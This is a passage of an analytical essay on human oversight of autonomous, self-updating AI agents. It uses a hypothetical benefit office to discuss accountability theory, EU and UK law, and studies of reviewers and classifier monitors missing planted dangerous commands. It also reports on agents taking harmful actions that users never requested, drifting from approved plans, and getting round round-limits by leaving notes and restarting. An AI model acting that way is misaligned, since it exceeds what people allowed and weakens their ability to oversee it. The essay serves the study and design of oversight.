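These accounts were easiest to apply when a system made one identifiable decision at a time. An agent may take forty small actions, each reasonable, and produce an outcome its users would never have chosen. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) restate the theory for this situation.

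They distinguish proximal reasons, which bear on the next action, from distal reasons, which are broader plans, values and commitments. In their example, an agent manages a research leader's correspondence and declines meetings when her calendar is full or the request is unimportant. Each refusal is defensible, but by the end of the week most have gone to students, whose requests tend to arrive at short notice. The agent has tracked her reasons for declining each meeting but not her commitment to supervising students.

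Approving every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and reviewing totals afterwards may come too late. Baum and colleagues propose that she write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It states the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, which considerations should guide it when no rule applies, and when it must refer a matter to her. After each period of work, she compares the record with the agenda and revises both her instructions and the system's limits. She still intervenes during the work, but on conditions she set in advance.

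For a benefit inquiry, the agenda might require the system to establish March's earnings, get permission before contacting a landlord, treat the risk of homelessness as a reason for delay, and return the case to an officer if the subject of the inquiry changes. The last instruction would apply if an inquiry about payslips turned into a search for an undeclared partner.

Baum and colleagues also argue that the person who sets the agenda must answer for harm within the scope of her role even if she did nothing wrong. Answering means giving reasons, and it leads to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. Separating the duty to explain from blame makes sense for a benefit office, where the tenant needs an explanation whether or not anyone was negligent. But the proposal is a philosophical specification, and current agents may not be able to follow such an agenda reliably.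 Baum and colleagues accept that a high-risk system that can't meet their requirements shouldn't be used until it can.

### The four benefit systems

Ranking the four versions of the benefit system by the two conditions gives a less obvious order than ranking them by the number of human approvals.

| Version | Which reasons affect the outcome? | Who could understand it and answer for it? |
|---|---|---|
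| Advisory | Those in the score, plus any the officer notices | The officer, if she knows what the score leaves out |
| Automatic | Only those built into the score and threshold | Whoever chose the model and threshold, if they understand both |
| Step-by-step | Those the system finds, plus the officer's at each step | The officer for each step, but perhaps nobody for the inquiry as a whole |
| Unaided | Those the system finds, as its notes lead it to interpret them | The designers at launch, and possibly nobody a year later |

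Autonomy makes control harder at the moment of decision. Suppose the tenant's recorded earnings doubled in March because her employer repaid wages it had wrongly withheld. An officer who heard this could see that March was unusual. The automated system has no field for back pay, so it stops her payments. Once a city removes the officer, every reason that might matter has to be in the software, or in the rules for handing cases over, before the case arrives.

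This requirement is demanding, but a narrow task might meet it. If the automatic version handled only tenants with one employer, a fixed salary and complete records, and sent everyone else to an officer, it might well track the city's reasons better than an officer with a confirm button.

Iteration makes control harder to maintain over time. Tracking can fail after the city has approved the system, for example if accumulated notes about a landlord lead the unaided version to treat a case as possible fraud when it would once have requested another copy of the lease. The system would then be responding differently to the same facts, even though the city's reasons for investigating people hadn't changed.

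Tracing weakens as well. The engineer who tested the system in January can explain how it behaved then, but by June his explanation is out of date, and he may have changed jobs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that someone be in a position to understand the system, so the requirement is still met if an official can realistically read the notes and test their effect. Access to the file does little to meet it if there are 3,000 notes and nobody has time to read them.

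Freezing the system would keep the engineer's knowledge current, but it could damage tracking. If the council decides in April that a student's part-time earnings should no longer count, a system that still applies the old rule isn't responding to the city's reasons. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, 2023) identifies this tension between the two conditions. A system must adapt to new circumstances to keep tracking people's reasons, but if it adapts by itself, the people concerned will probably lose their moral understanding of it, and tracing fails.

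Their remedy is for people and software to monitor the system together. They agree beforehand on what to watch and who watches it. Either can raise a problem, but a person makes the final decision about any change, and the system logs the reasoning. In the benefit office, the software could propose a note about a landlord, but the note would not affect other tenants until a named official accepted it. This would restore both conditions, though it would take more time. The chapter illustrates this design proposal with a negotiation assistant, but does not show whether officials would examine the three-thousandth note properly.

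The unaided version is the hardest to control because it combines the two strains.

### Can anyone measure it?

The theory is of little use to a city if nobody can tell whether a system meets its conditions. Tracking depends on what would have happened in other circumstances, which logs do not record directly.

For software, though, people can create those circumstances. Suppose the city takes 100 files in which a valid explanation accounts for a gap in earnings, and copies each file with the explanation removed. The system should stop the payment only in the copy. If it does so in 30 pairs, stops both payments in 60 and stops neither in 10, it has responded correctly to the explanation less than a third of the time. Its overall accuracy could hide this. If only one gap in twenty has a valid explanation, the system would still decide 87.5% of cases correctly, because it stops 90% of the payments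 it should stop and continues 40% of those it should continue.

Such tests can cover only the reasons that someone thought to vary. They also leave out the people involved, and tracing depends on what those people understand. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a study by Suryana and colleagues that applied both conditions through interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance features. The paper suggests similar interviews for people who work with software agents. An interviewer might ask when a person must approve an action. If the officer, her manager and the supplier give different answers, they lack a shared understanding of who is responsible. But interviews record what people believe about their control, and an officer who is confident in hers could be wrong.

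Neither method shows how much tracking is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people may have to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. The council can learn from measurement that the system ignores 60 in every 100 valid explanations, but it must then decide how many it will tolerate. Safety standards for bridges and medicines involve the same kind of decision, so the theory is limited but still useful.

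### Whose reasons?

A harder problem is that people's reasons conflict. The finance department wants to recover overpayments quickly. The housing department wants to prevent evictions, which also cost the city money. The tenant wants time to find her payslips. A system can't respond fully to all of them, and an engineer can't tell from the phrase "the relevant human reasons" which should prevail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who disagree about values may also disagree about whether a system is tracking the right ones.

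In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tries to resolve an ambiguity in their account. According to Baum and colleagues, he argues that the reasons that matter are those that really count for or against an action, regardless of what motivates the person in charge. For example, an official may stop a payment because she wants to meet a savings target, but that wish doesn't necessarily justify stopping it.

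This makes the theory depend less on the preferences of whoever has power, but as Veluwenkamp himself points out, it creates another difficulty because some reasons may apply to everyone. If everyone has reason to prevent homelessness, a system that responds to this reason isn't thereby responding to any particular person, so tracking can't show who is responsible.

Baum and colleagues answer that people's roles determine which reasons go on the agenda. Preventing homelessness may be a reason for everyone, but the head of the benefit office has a specific duty to consider it before she stops a payment. This answer works fairly well for identifying who must explain a decision, but it gives her no way to weigh homelessness against overpayment when her role includes duties about both. That choice belongs to the elected council. At best, the theory can require the council to state its choice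 openly, where tenants can challenge it, instead of leaving it to a supplier who sets a threshold.

### Does the theory permit too much?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. On their account, the attack is under meaningful human control, because the weapon does what she wants and she is plainly responsible. A city that set its threshold low to drive poor tenants away would also be in control of its system.

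The theory is meant to secure responsibility, not to guarantee good decisions, so this result does not seem to be a defect. The tenant would have a clear case against the council. But the example does reveal a difficulty with the tracking condition. If the system need respond only to the commander's bad reasons, it is unclear how much the word "moral" adds to "relevant moral reasons". Veluwenkamp's reading would avoid this result, but it would make control depend on a judgment about which reasons are good.

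Critics of delegation object instead that the theory would let a council stop people's rent money for years without anyone reading a file, provided it had written an excellent agenda, tested the system well enough and named a responsible official. Part of the reply is that the tests would have to be extremely good, since tenants' circumstances vary in ways no council can list. Having someone in the office would often be the only practical way to respond to an unforeseen reason.

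That reply depends on the limits of software, which may change. It also doesn't address the possibility that the tenant is owed a hearing from a person, however well the machine would judge her. Some opponents of autonomous weapons similarly argue that leaving a decision about life and death to a machine is wrong in principle, no matter how advanced the machine is. A theory of who is responsible can't refute that argument, because the argument isn't about responsibility. A city could accept the theory's two conditions and still guarantee a hearing.

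Delegation can also create a convincing appearance of control. Baum and colleagues warn that agendas, inspection records and revision histories may become paperwork that changes nothing. They say their safeguards make this easier to identify but don't prevent it.

### How the law treats autonomy

European data-protection law treats automated decisions differently depending on whether a person is involved in making them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, prohibits decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person if they are based "solely" on automated processing. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that includes safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the basis is contract or consent, the person can at least obtain human intervention, give their view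 and contest the result.

The automatic and unaided versions of the benefit system fall under Article 22, so an EU city would need a law authorising them. The advisory and step-by-step versions seem to fall outside it because an officer takes part, but whether they do depends on what counts as taking part.

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls a system "quasi-automated" if people merely rubber-stamp its output. He describes border police who receive the names of passengers that software has marked as possible criminals. An officer formally decides whom to search, but if she can't ignore an individual lead, the software has in effect decided, while she is personally liable for the mistake. He proposes seven signs to look for:

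- how much time the person has for the task
- how well qualified they are for it
- how much liability they carry if it goes wrong
- what support they receive
- whether they must adapt to the system, or it to them
- whether they can see all the relevant information
- whether they have the authority to change the decision and regularly use it

Heavy liability counts as a warning sign, since an organisation may be keeping someone in place mainly to take the blame. The last sign needs careful interpretation, because an officer may seldom disagree with a system that is seldom wrong. Still, the list as a whole describes the officer with the confirm button very well. European data-protection authorities had already taken a similar view in guidance that Wagner quotes. They required oversight to be more than "a token gesture" and the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

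The EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in Article 22 in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, the agency would escape Article 22 because it made no loan decision, and the bank would be unable to explain a score it hadn't calculated.

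Under the judgment, if an outside supplier in the advisory version calculates each tenant's risk score and officers almost always follow it, that score may count as the decision even though an officer signs every letter. The case concerned a private lender, and courts will have to work out how strongly officers must rely on a score for it to count as the decision. But the judgment's test, much like the tracking condition, concerns what determines the outcome.

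Britain has kept a similar test but relaxed its restrictions on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Organisations may make most significant decisions this way if they tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data.

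A British council could therefore automate these decisions more freely than before, at least for claims that involve no sensitive information. The change moves human involvement from before the decision to after it. That may be adequate when a shop refuses a discount, but a tenant who loses housing support may fall behind on rent and face action from the landlord before the human review they have a right to request is finished.

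The EU's AI Act regulates the design of systems as well as individual decisions. Its list of high-risk uses includes software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, in proportion to the risk, the level of autonomy and the context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice unexpected behaviour, resist the tendency to over-rely on the system's output, interpret and override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

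Article 14 comes closer to meeting both of the theory's conditions than a rule based on whether someone took part, but its wording fits a single output better than a forty-step inquiry. Baum and colleagues propose reading "unexpected performance" as covering an agent's whole course of action. That interpretation is reasonable, but regulators and courts have not yet settled it.

Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefit decisions, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

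### How the law treats iteration

The law addresses iteration much less, and mostly in the form of learning. Article 3(1) of the AI Act, in force since February 2025, defines an AI system as one that operates with varying levels of autonomy and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because of the word "may", the definition also covers systems with fixed weights. But adaptiveness does not include carry-over that lasts for only one case.

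Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, object that this definition misses how agents work. They argue that autonomy is the structural change from a single output to a continuous loop of reasoning, acting and observing, not a level. They are right that the loop matters and that the definition omits it. But the step-by-step version also has this loop, and an officer approves every action in it. Lawmakers could add the loop to the definition and keep the levels, since systems with the same loop can differ in how much they do without human approval.

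Article 15(4) covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers of these systems must eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any such loops with suitable measures. A benefit system that kept updating itself on the results of its own fraud checks would be an obvious case.

But feedback loops can also arise in systems that don't continue to learn. Read literally, Article 15(4) wouldn't cover the automatic version, whose weights are fixed, even if past stoppages counted against a tenant's next claim. It is also unclear how the provision applies to a model that the city retrains every January but otherwise leaves fixed, or to one that learns only through notes in a memory file. The Act's general duties to manage risks and monitor systems after release might cover these cases,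 but they don't mention feedback loops.

Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system that undergoes a substantial modification needs a new conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment.

This is a practical compromise, since a fresh assessment after every update would make learning systems almost unusable. It also supports tracing, because someone has to think through the planned changes and write them down. But its value depends largely on how specific the plan is. A supplier might declare that the system will store notes about past cases and remain at least 85% accurate. The system could then come to rely on addresses instead of earnings while remaining that accurate, so it would comply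 with the plan but no longer track the city's reasons. A better plan would also state which facts must never change an outcome. The city could check this by altering those facts in copies of files and seeing whether the outcomes change.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) calls for rules on when a single certification is enough, when assurance must be continuous, who watches for drift and who can suspend approval. For the benefit system, whether a single certification is enough should depend more on carry-over than on autonomy, because stored notes can change the system's behaviour without any update.

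Until December 2027, an EU tenant whose payment stops automatically must rely mainly on data-protection law and her country's rules on benefits. Article 22 can help her challenge a fully automated decision, but it doesn't require the city to check whether the system still behaves as it did when the city approved it.

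## How well people can check autonomous, iterating systems

Requiring an officer to take part in a decision protects the tenant only if the officer can recognise a wrong decision and prevent it. Studies of people who supervise automated systems give little support to lawmakers' usual assumption that she can, and newer evidence from people who use AI agents is not much more encouraging.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

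Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. By their definition, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has:

- causal power, or the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it
- epistemic access, or enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy
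- self-control, or the ability to decide on any available course of action and carry it out
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to do the job properly

In their account, someone with power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome but may still be a bad overseer. For example, a racist who supervises a university's admissions software would be fully responsible for the result, but might make it worse by overriding the software whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

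An overseer can also have the right intentions but no power. A stop button might not work, or the office might routinely ignore her objections. Sterz and colleagues call these pseudo-options, and distinguish them from real options that are merely unattractive. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) gives examples closer to unattractive options. In 5 of the 30 products in the index, users couldn't easily intervene between sending a request and the agent finishing. On some business platforms, the only choice was to stop every agent or withdraw the whole system. An officer who had to halt all of the city's claims to save one tenant's payment would have causal power but would hardly ever use it.

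Working conditions affect the other requirements. If the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the overseer lacks self-control in the relevant sense. If she must file a report each time she overrides the system, she may avoid overriding it. Her intentions may also conflict if her manager judges her by the money she saves. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) therefore draws on job design research, on the reasoning that people who find their work meaningful are more likely to want to do it well.

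Autonomy mainly threatens the officer's causal power, because the payment may stop before the officer can act. Iteration mainly threatens epistemic access because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. An officer can therefore approve every request in an inquiry without agreeing to what the inquiry becomes.

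Sterz and colleagues drew the four conditions from work in psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, and did not test them on overseers at work. They also don't specify how much knowledge or power is enough. But the conditions are useful for working out why a particular arrangement fails, which matters because more authority won't help an officer who lacks time.

### Automation bias and lost awareness

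Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", according to a definition that Sterz and colleagues quote. It produces two types of error. An officer makes an error of omission if she misses a problem because the system raised no alert, and an error of commission if she follows its recommendation even though the payslips in front of her contradict it.

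Reliable systems make the bias more likely. Suppose the benefit system is right about 98 of every 100 payments it proposes to stop, and a proper check takes ten minutes. Even if the officer never misses a mistake, she spends more than eight hours checking for each one she finds, so it is rational for her to turn to other work. If nothing bad seems to happen for a while, she may develop what psychologists call learned carelessness.

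Loss of situational awareness is a separate problem. Researchers who study pilots and other operators use "situational awareness" to mean knowing what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A person can lose it even if she doesn't trust the machine, because she hasn't been doing the work. An officer who takes over a benefit inquiry at the thirty-fifth exchange may be suspicious of the system and still not know that the payslip from the sixth exchange covered five weeks. She needs the record and enough time to read it, and telling her to be more sceptical wouldn't help.

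Both problems can worsen over time, because automating part of a job can erode the skills people need for the rest. The usual remedies have mixed results. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Explaining a system's recommendation can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the output has shown more promise. This suits the advisory version of the benefit system, where the officer could read the file before seeing the score. It is harder to apply in a forty-step inquiry, because the system has already chosen which documents are in the file.

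### When oversight rules protect the system

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Very few offered evidence that the oversight they described would improve decisions.

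Green argues that most of the evidence suggests people can't reliably check automated decisions. London police judged matches from a live facial-recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often departed from recommendations based on risk scores, but mostly to detain people recommended for release. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

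Green then argues that if people can't reliably correct an algorithm, a rule requiring them to oversee it does harm. The rule reassures the public, so an agency can adopt a tool that it would otherwise have had to improve or abandon. It also shifts blame from those who put the tool into use to those who oversee it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief all blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the companies had chosen to put it into use.

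A Wisconsin case, *State v. Loomis*, shows how oversight can become an excuse. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no point in using scores if they can't affect any sentence, and that if they do affect sentences, their use can't be excused by saying they had no effect.

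Green's argument about false reassurance is more persuasive than his claim that people are bad overseers, which is true on average but has exceptions. He cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Accuracy comparisons also count all errors equally, but an officer who makes more errors overall may still prevent the most serious ones.

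Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than leaving decisions to the machine. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all, produce evidence that any human checks on it work, and win public approval. The burden of proof would then fall on the council instead of the tenant. But the system's stored notes would build up after adoption, so the council would have to repeat the procedure, or at least the tests, as they did.

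### Experienced users of a coding agent

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some of the largest studies of how people supervise agents in practice. Its programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before each action by default, but users could let it proceed without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used this full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

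More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic concluded that people shift from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. On this view, oversight depends on people being in a position to intervene, and a law requiring them to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

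The Decoder put it less favourably in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, writing in a heading that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". The figures can support either reading, partly because they count interruptions per turn. Suppose a new user's turns average 10 actions and an experienced user's average 30. Interrupting 5% of the new user's turns would mean one interruption per 200 actions, while interrupting 9% of the experienced user's turns would mean one per 333, so the experienced user would interrupt less often per action.

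Not all interruptions catch mistakes. Users supplied missing technical information or corrections in 32% of them, and stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in another 17%. In 7%, they had received enough help. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that its default settings pushed beginners towards approving each action. People who reached 750 sessions may also have differed from those who gave up after ten.

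The study therefore shows a different kind of oversight, but not whether it is weaker. To find that out, Anthropic would have needed to measure how many harmful actions each group failed to stop. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in complex ones. This is concerning because complex tasks are harder to follow. Both figures are upper estimates, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

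Agents also limit their own autonomy by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Such questions help when a request is ambiguous, but they don't catch mistakes the agent is confident about.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026, Anthropic published a more direct test. It had decided to make "auto mode" the default in Claude Code on several plans, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the reasons. In this mode, another AI program, called a classifier, reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.

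Users had been rejecting only 3% of requests to approve a single action. Most of the actions were probably safe, so the low rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they were evidently willing to say no when a question seemed worth considering.

For the experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked in a specially built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no harmful effect. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate didn't change.

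The relative difference between the person and the classifier grows much larger when one long task includes several dangerous commands. Suppose a task includes three, and the reviewer has the same chance of catching each, independently of the others. A person who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands will stop all three about 0.3% of the time (0.136³), while the classifier, which catches 89%, will stop all three about 70% of the time (0.89³). Even with the classifier, then, at least one gets through about 30% of the time. In reality the chances won't be independent, because a tired person who misses one command may well miss the next, and someone who catches the first might stop the task and check everything.

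By the published counts, these testers would also have added little to the classifier. They stopped 6 of the 116 commands it missed (about 5%) and 137 of the 937 it blocked (about 15%). Using both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too, since the testers would have stopped about 16 of them if the two had erred independently.

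Anthropic sells the product and was defending a decision to remove most of its permission requests, so the results need independent confirmation. The artificial setting could also have skewed the human figure in either direction. The testers may have been less careful because they had no files of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew they were being observed. More fundamentally, Anthropic did not report how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked in the same experiment, which matters because a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

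Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Another model graded the harm. But these are percentages of sessions that a safety system had already flagged, so they don't show which mode was harmful more often overall. If there had been 100,000 sessions of each type, and the system had flagged 1,000 manual ones and 5,000 in auto mode, the same percentages would mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 120 harmful auto-mode ones. These totals are invented, and the real ones might favour auto mode even more strongly than the percentages do. Users also chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

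The experiment is still good evidence that asking someone to approve a long series of technical commands is a weak safeguard. It provides much less evidence about replacing a benefit officer with a classifier. An expert can recognize a command that would delete a database by reading it, but a wrongful decision to stop a tenant's payment looks the same in the software as a correct one, and a reviewer can tell them apart only by knowing the rules and reading the payslips. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to systems in active use.

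### What independent studies add

Human reviewers did considerably better in an experiment with people outside the software industry. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the seven.

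Several differences from Anthropic's experiment could explain the gap. The session was short, more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, and each request described the action in plain language, including any money or recipient involved. Some participants may have welcomed the extra help, so the 60% isn't quite a success rate. Nearly nine in ten approved a phone call to the airport that nobody had asked for.

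In Yan's other two groups, most oversight failures happened when participants were asked to approve an action. In one group, a model reviewed the actions first, let eight through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants still approved 46% of those seven. In the other group, people set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This group blocked only about 40% of the out-of-task actions, and participants had approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead when asked about them. Participants in all three groups reported feeling a high degree of control. Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group without random assignment, so comparisons with that group are a little less secure.

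A survey of 203 developers gives mixed evidence for Anthropic's idea that experienced users replace approval with better oversight. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to look less closely at requests, and the survey found no sign that they compensated with other safeguards. However, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary, which fits Anthropic's account. Only 20% kept or audited a log of the agent's actions.

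Caution in one task didn't reliably carry over to another. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action without looking closely. Knowing the risks didn't seem to help either. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% versus 43%). Developers who inspected the exact lines the agent had changed tended to approve several risky actions more carefully. Wu and colleagues suggest that this gives people something concrete to check. Their sample wasn't representative, and the developers reported their own behaviour.

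How well people can check an agent's actions also depends on what the approval request tells them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A benefit officer who sees "update record 4471, status 3" has the same problem. She could more easily judge a request that said "stop Ms Khan's rent payment on Friday because her March earnings were £160 above the figure she declared".

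Agents may also learn the wrong preferences from the people who review them. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

None of these studies observed officials using an agent to decide a claim, so a city can't assume their percentages apply to its own officers, but it can measure how well those officers check. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approval is a formality, the system's real autonomy is higher than its stated level. It recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and testing reviewers with deliberately wrong proposals that the software intercepts before they take effect. If a city inserted twenty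 of these a month and its officers stopped four, it could estimate that they were preventing perhaps a fifth of such errors, provided the planted cases resembled the real ones.

### Spending attention where it matters

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who receives five requests with one who receives three hundred. The second reviewer has more chances to stop a malicious action, but is more likely to approve one out of habit. The safest number of requests is therefore lower than the maximum. A city could use several other measures instead of asking officers to approve every step.

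| Measure | What it limits | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving plans | Autonomy at the start of a task | Work waits until someone reads the plan | Later results change the task |
| Consent for irreversible acts | Autonomy at a few important points | Delay when speed matters | Reversible steps combine to cause lasting harm |
| Limiting rounds | Iteration within a task | Long inquiries take more staff time | Stored notes carry the work into a new run |
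| Freezing learning between reviews | Iteration from one task to the next | Known mistakes last until the next review | People and their circumstances still change |
| Auditing samples | Neither directly, but it can reveal faults caused by both | Skilled staff must reinvestigate cases | Rare faults escape, and some harm is already done |
| Appeals | Autonomy, after the decision | Hearings, and payments during the appeal | Many people don't appeal |

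### Plans and irreversible acts

The officer can see from a plan what a series of actions is for. "Check whether March earnings rose, using payslips first and then the employer, without contacting the landlord" takes a minute to read, and she can see at once if it goes too far. Forty separate requests would give her the same information in pieces. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, although many of those users may have simply preferred another approach. Nobody planted a dangerous plan, so the rate doesn't show that users would catch one.

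Approval at the start is weakest for an agent that iterates, because what the agent finds can change its purpose. One remedy is to require the agent to check with a person when it departs from the plan. Many developers in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted check-ins at such points, and 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Salerno and colleagues describe another study in which 48 participants preferred confirming an agent's progress partway through to confirming only at the end. But an agent may not detect that it has drifted from its instructions, so separate software should compare its requests with the approved plan.

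If the system needs the officer's consent before any irreversible act, she reviews the actions where a mistake would be hardest to repair. This needn't take much of her time. Anthropic's February study classed only 0.8% of the actions on its public service as apparently irreversible, and at that rate she would get one request for every 125 actions. The share would be higher in a benefit office, because most inquiries there end in a decision about money.

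Someone has to decide which actions are consequential. Yan tested a language model that sorted software tools by their consequences, and found that a simulated ban on a category would have missed 14% of the tools in it. A city has few enough powers to list by hand, and it should judge them by their effect on the tenant. Emailing her landlord is technically simple, but if the email reveals that she is under investigation, the city can't undo that.

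Waiting for consent in an emergency prolongs the harm. If a criminal has diverted a tenant's payments to another account, the money keeps going there until an officer answers. The city could let the system hold a payment for a day without consent, but not cancel one. Software can also run an agent in isolation, where its mistakes can't spread. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as safe but high-maintenance, since someone must configure each new capability. Isolation is of little use for the final step of a benefit claim, which has to affect the outside world.

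### Limits on rounds and on learning

A limit on rounds stops the agent after a set number of exchanges until someone reviews the record. With a 1% chance of error at each step and no repairs, a forty-step inquiry stays free of errors about 67% of the time. If an officer reviewed the record after the twentieth step and corrected every error made so far, that would rise to about 82%. In practice she would miss some errors, but she would be reading twenty steps while they were still fairly easy to follow. The review takes up her time, and a system that must finish within the limit might reach a conclusion on less evidence.

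A limit on exchanges per run fails if the agent can write itself a note, stop, and start a new run from where it left off. The city should therefore count exchanges per tenant. Even then, the limit does not address what the system learned from other people's cases.

Freezing learning between reviews deals with that gap. The system can propose notes from each case but can't use them until the next review. Reviews might take place every three months. Reviewers then run the current and updated versions on the same old files and examine every case where the outcomes differ. This is much more practical than reading 750 notes one at a time, though it will miss any effect the old files don't reveal.

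While its software is frozen, the system repeats mistakes it could have corrected. If officers discover in January that it misreads five-week payslips, tenants shouldn't have to wait until April for a fix, so the city needs a quick procedure for urgent repairs. Freezing the software also doesn't address carry-over through officers and tenants.

### Change control plans for medical software

American regulators face the same problem with medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to a device. This rule suits a metal implant better than a program that improves with new data. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

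The FDA's guidance for AI software, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts. A description of modifications specifies what may change. A modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release the update. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one change might affect another. A plan can cover both updates the software makes automatically and updates engineers make by hand.

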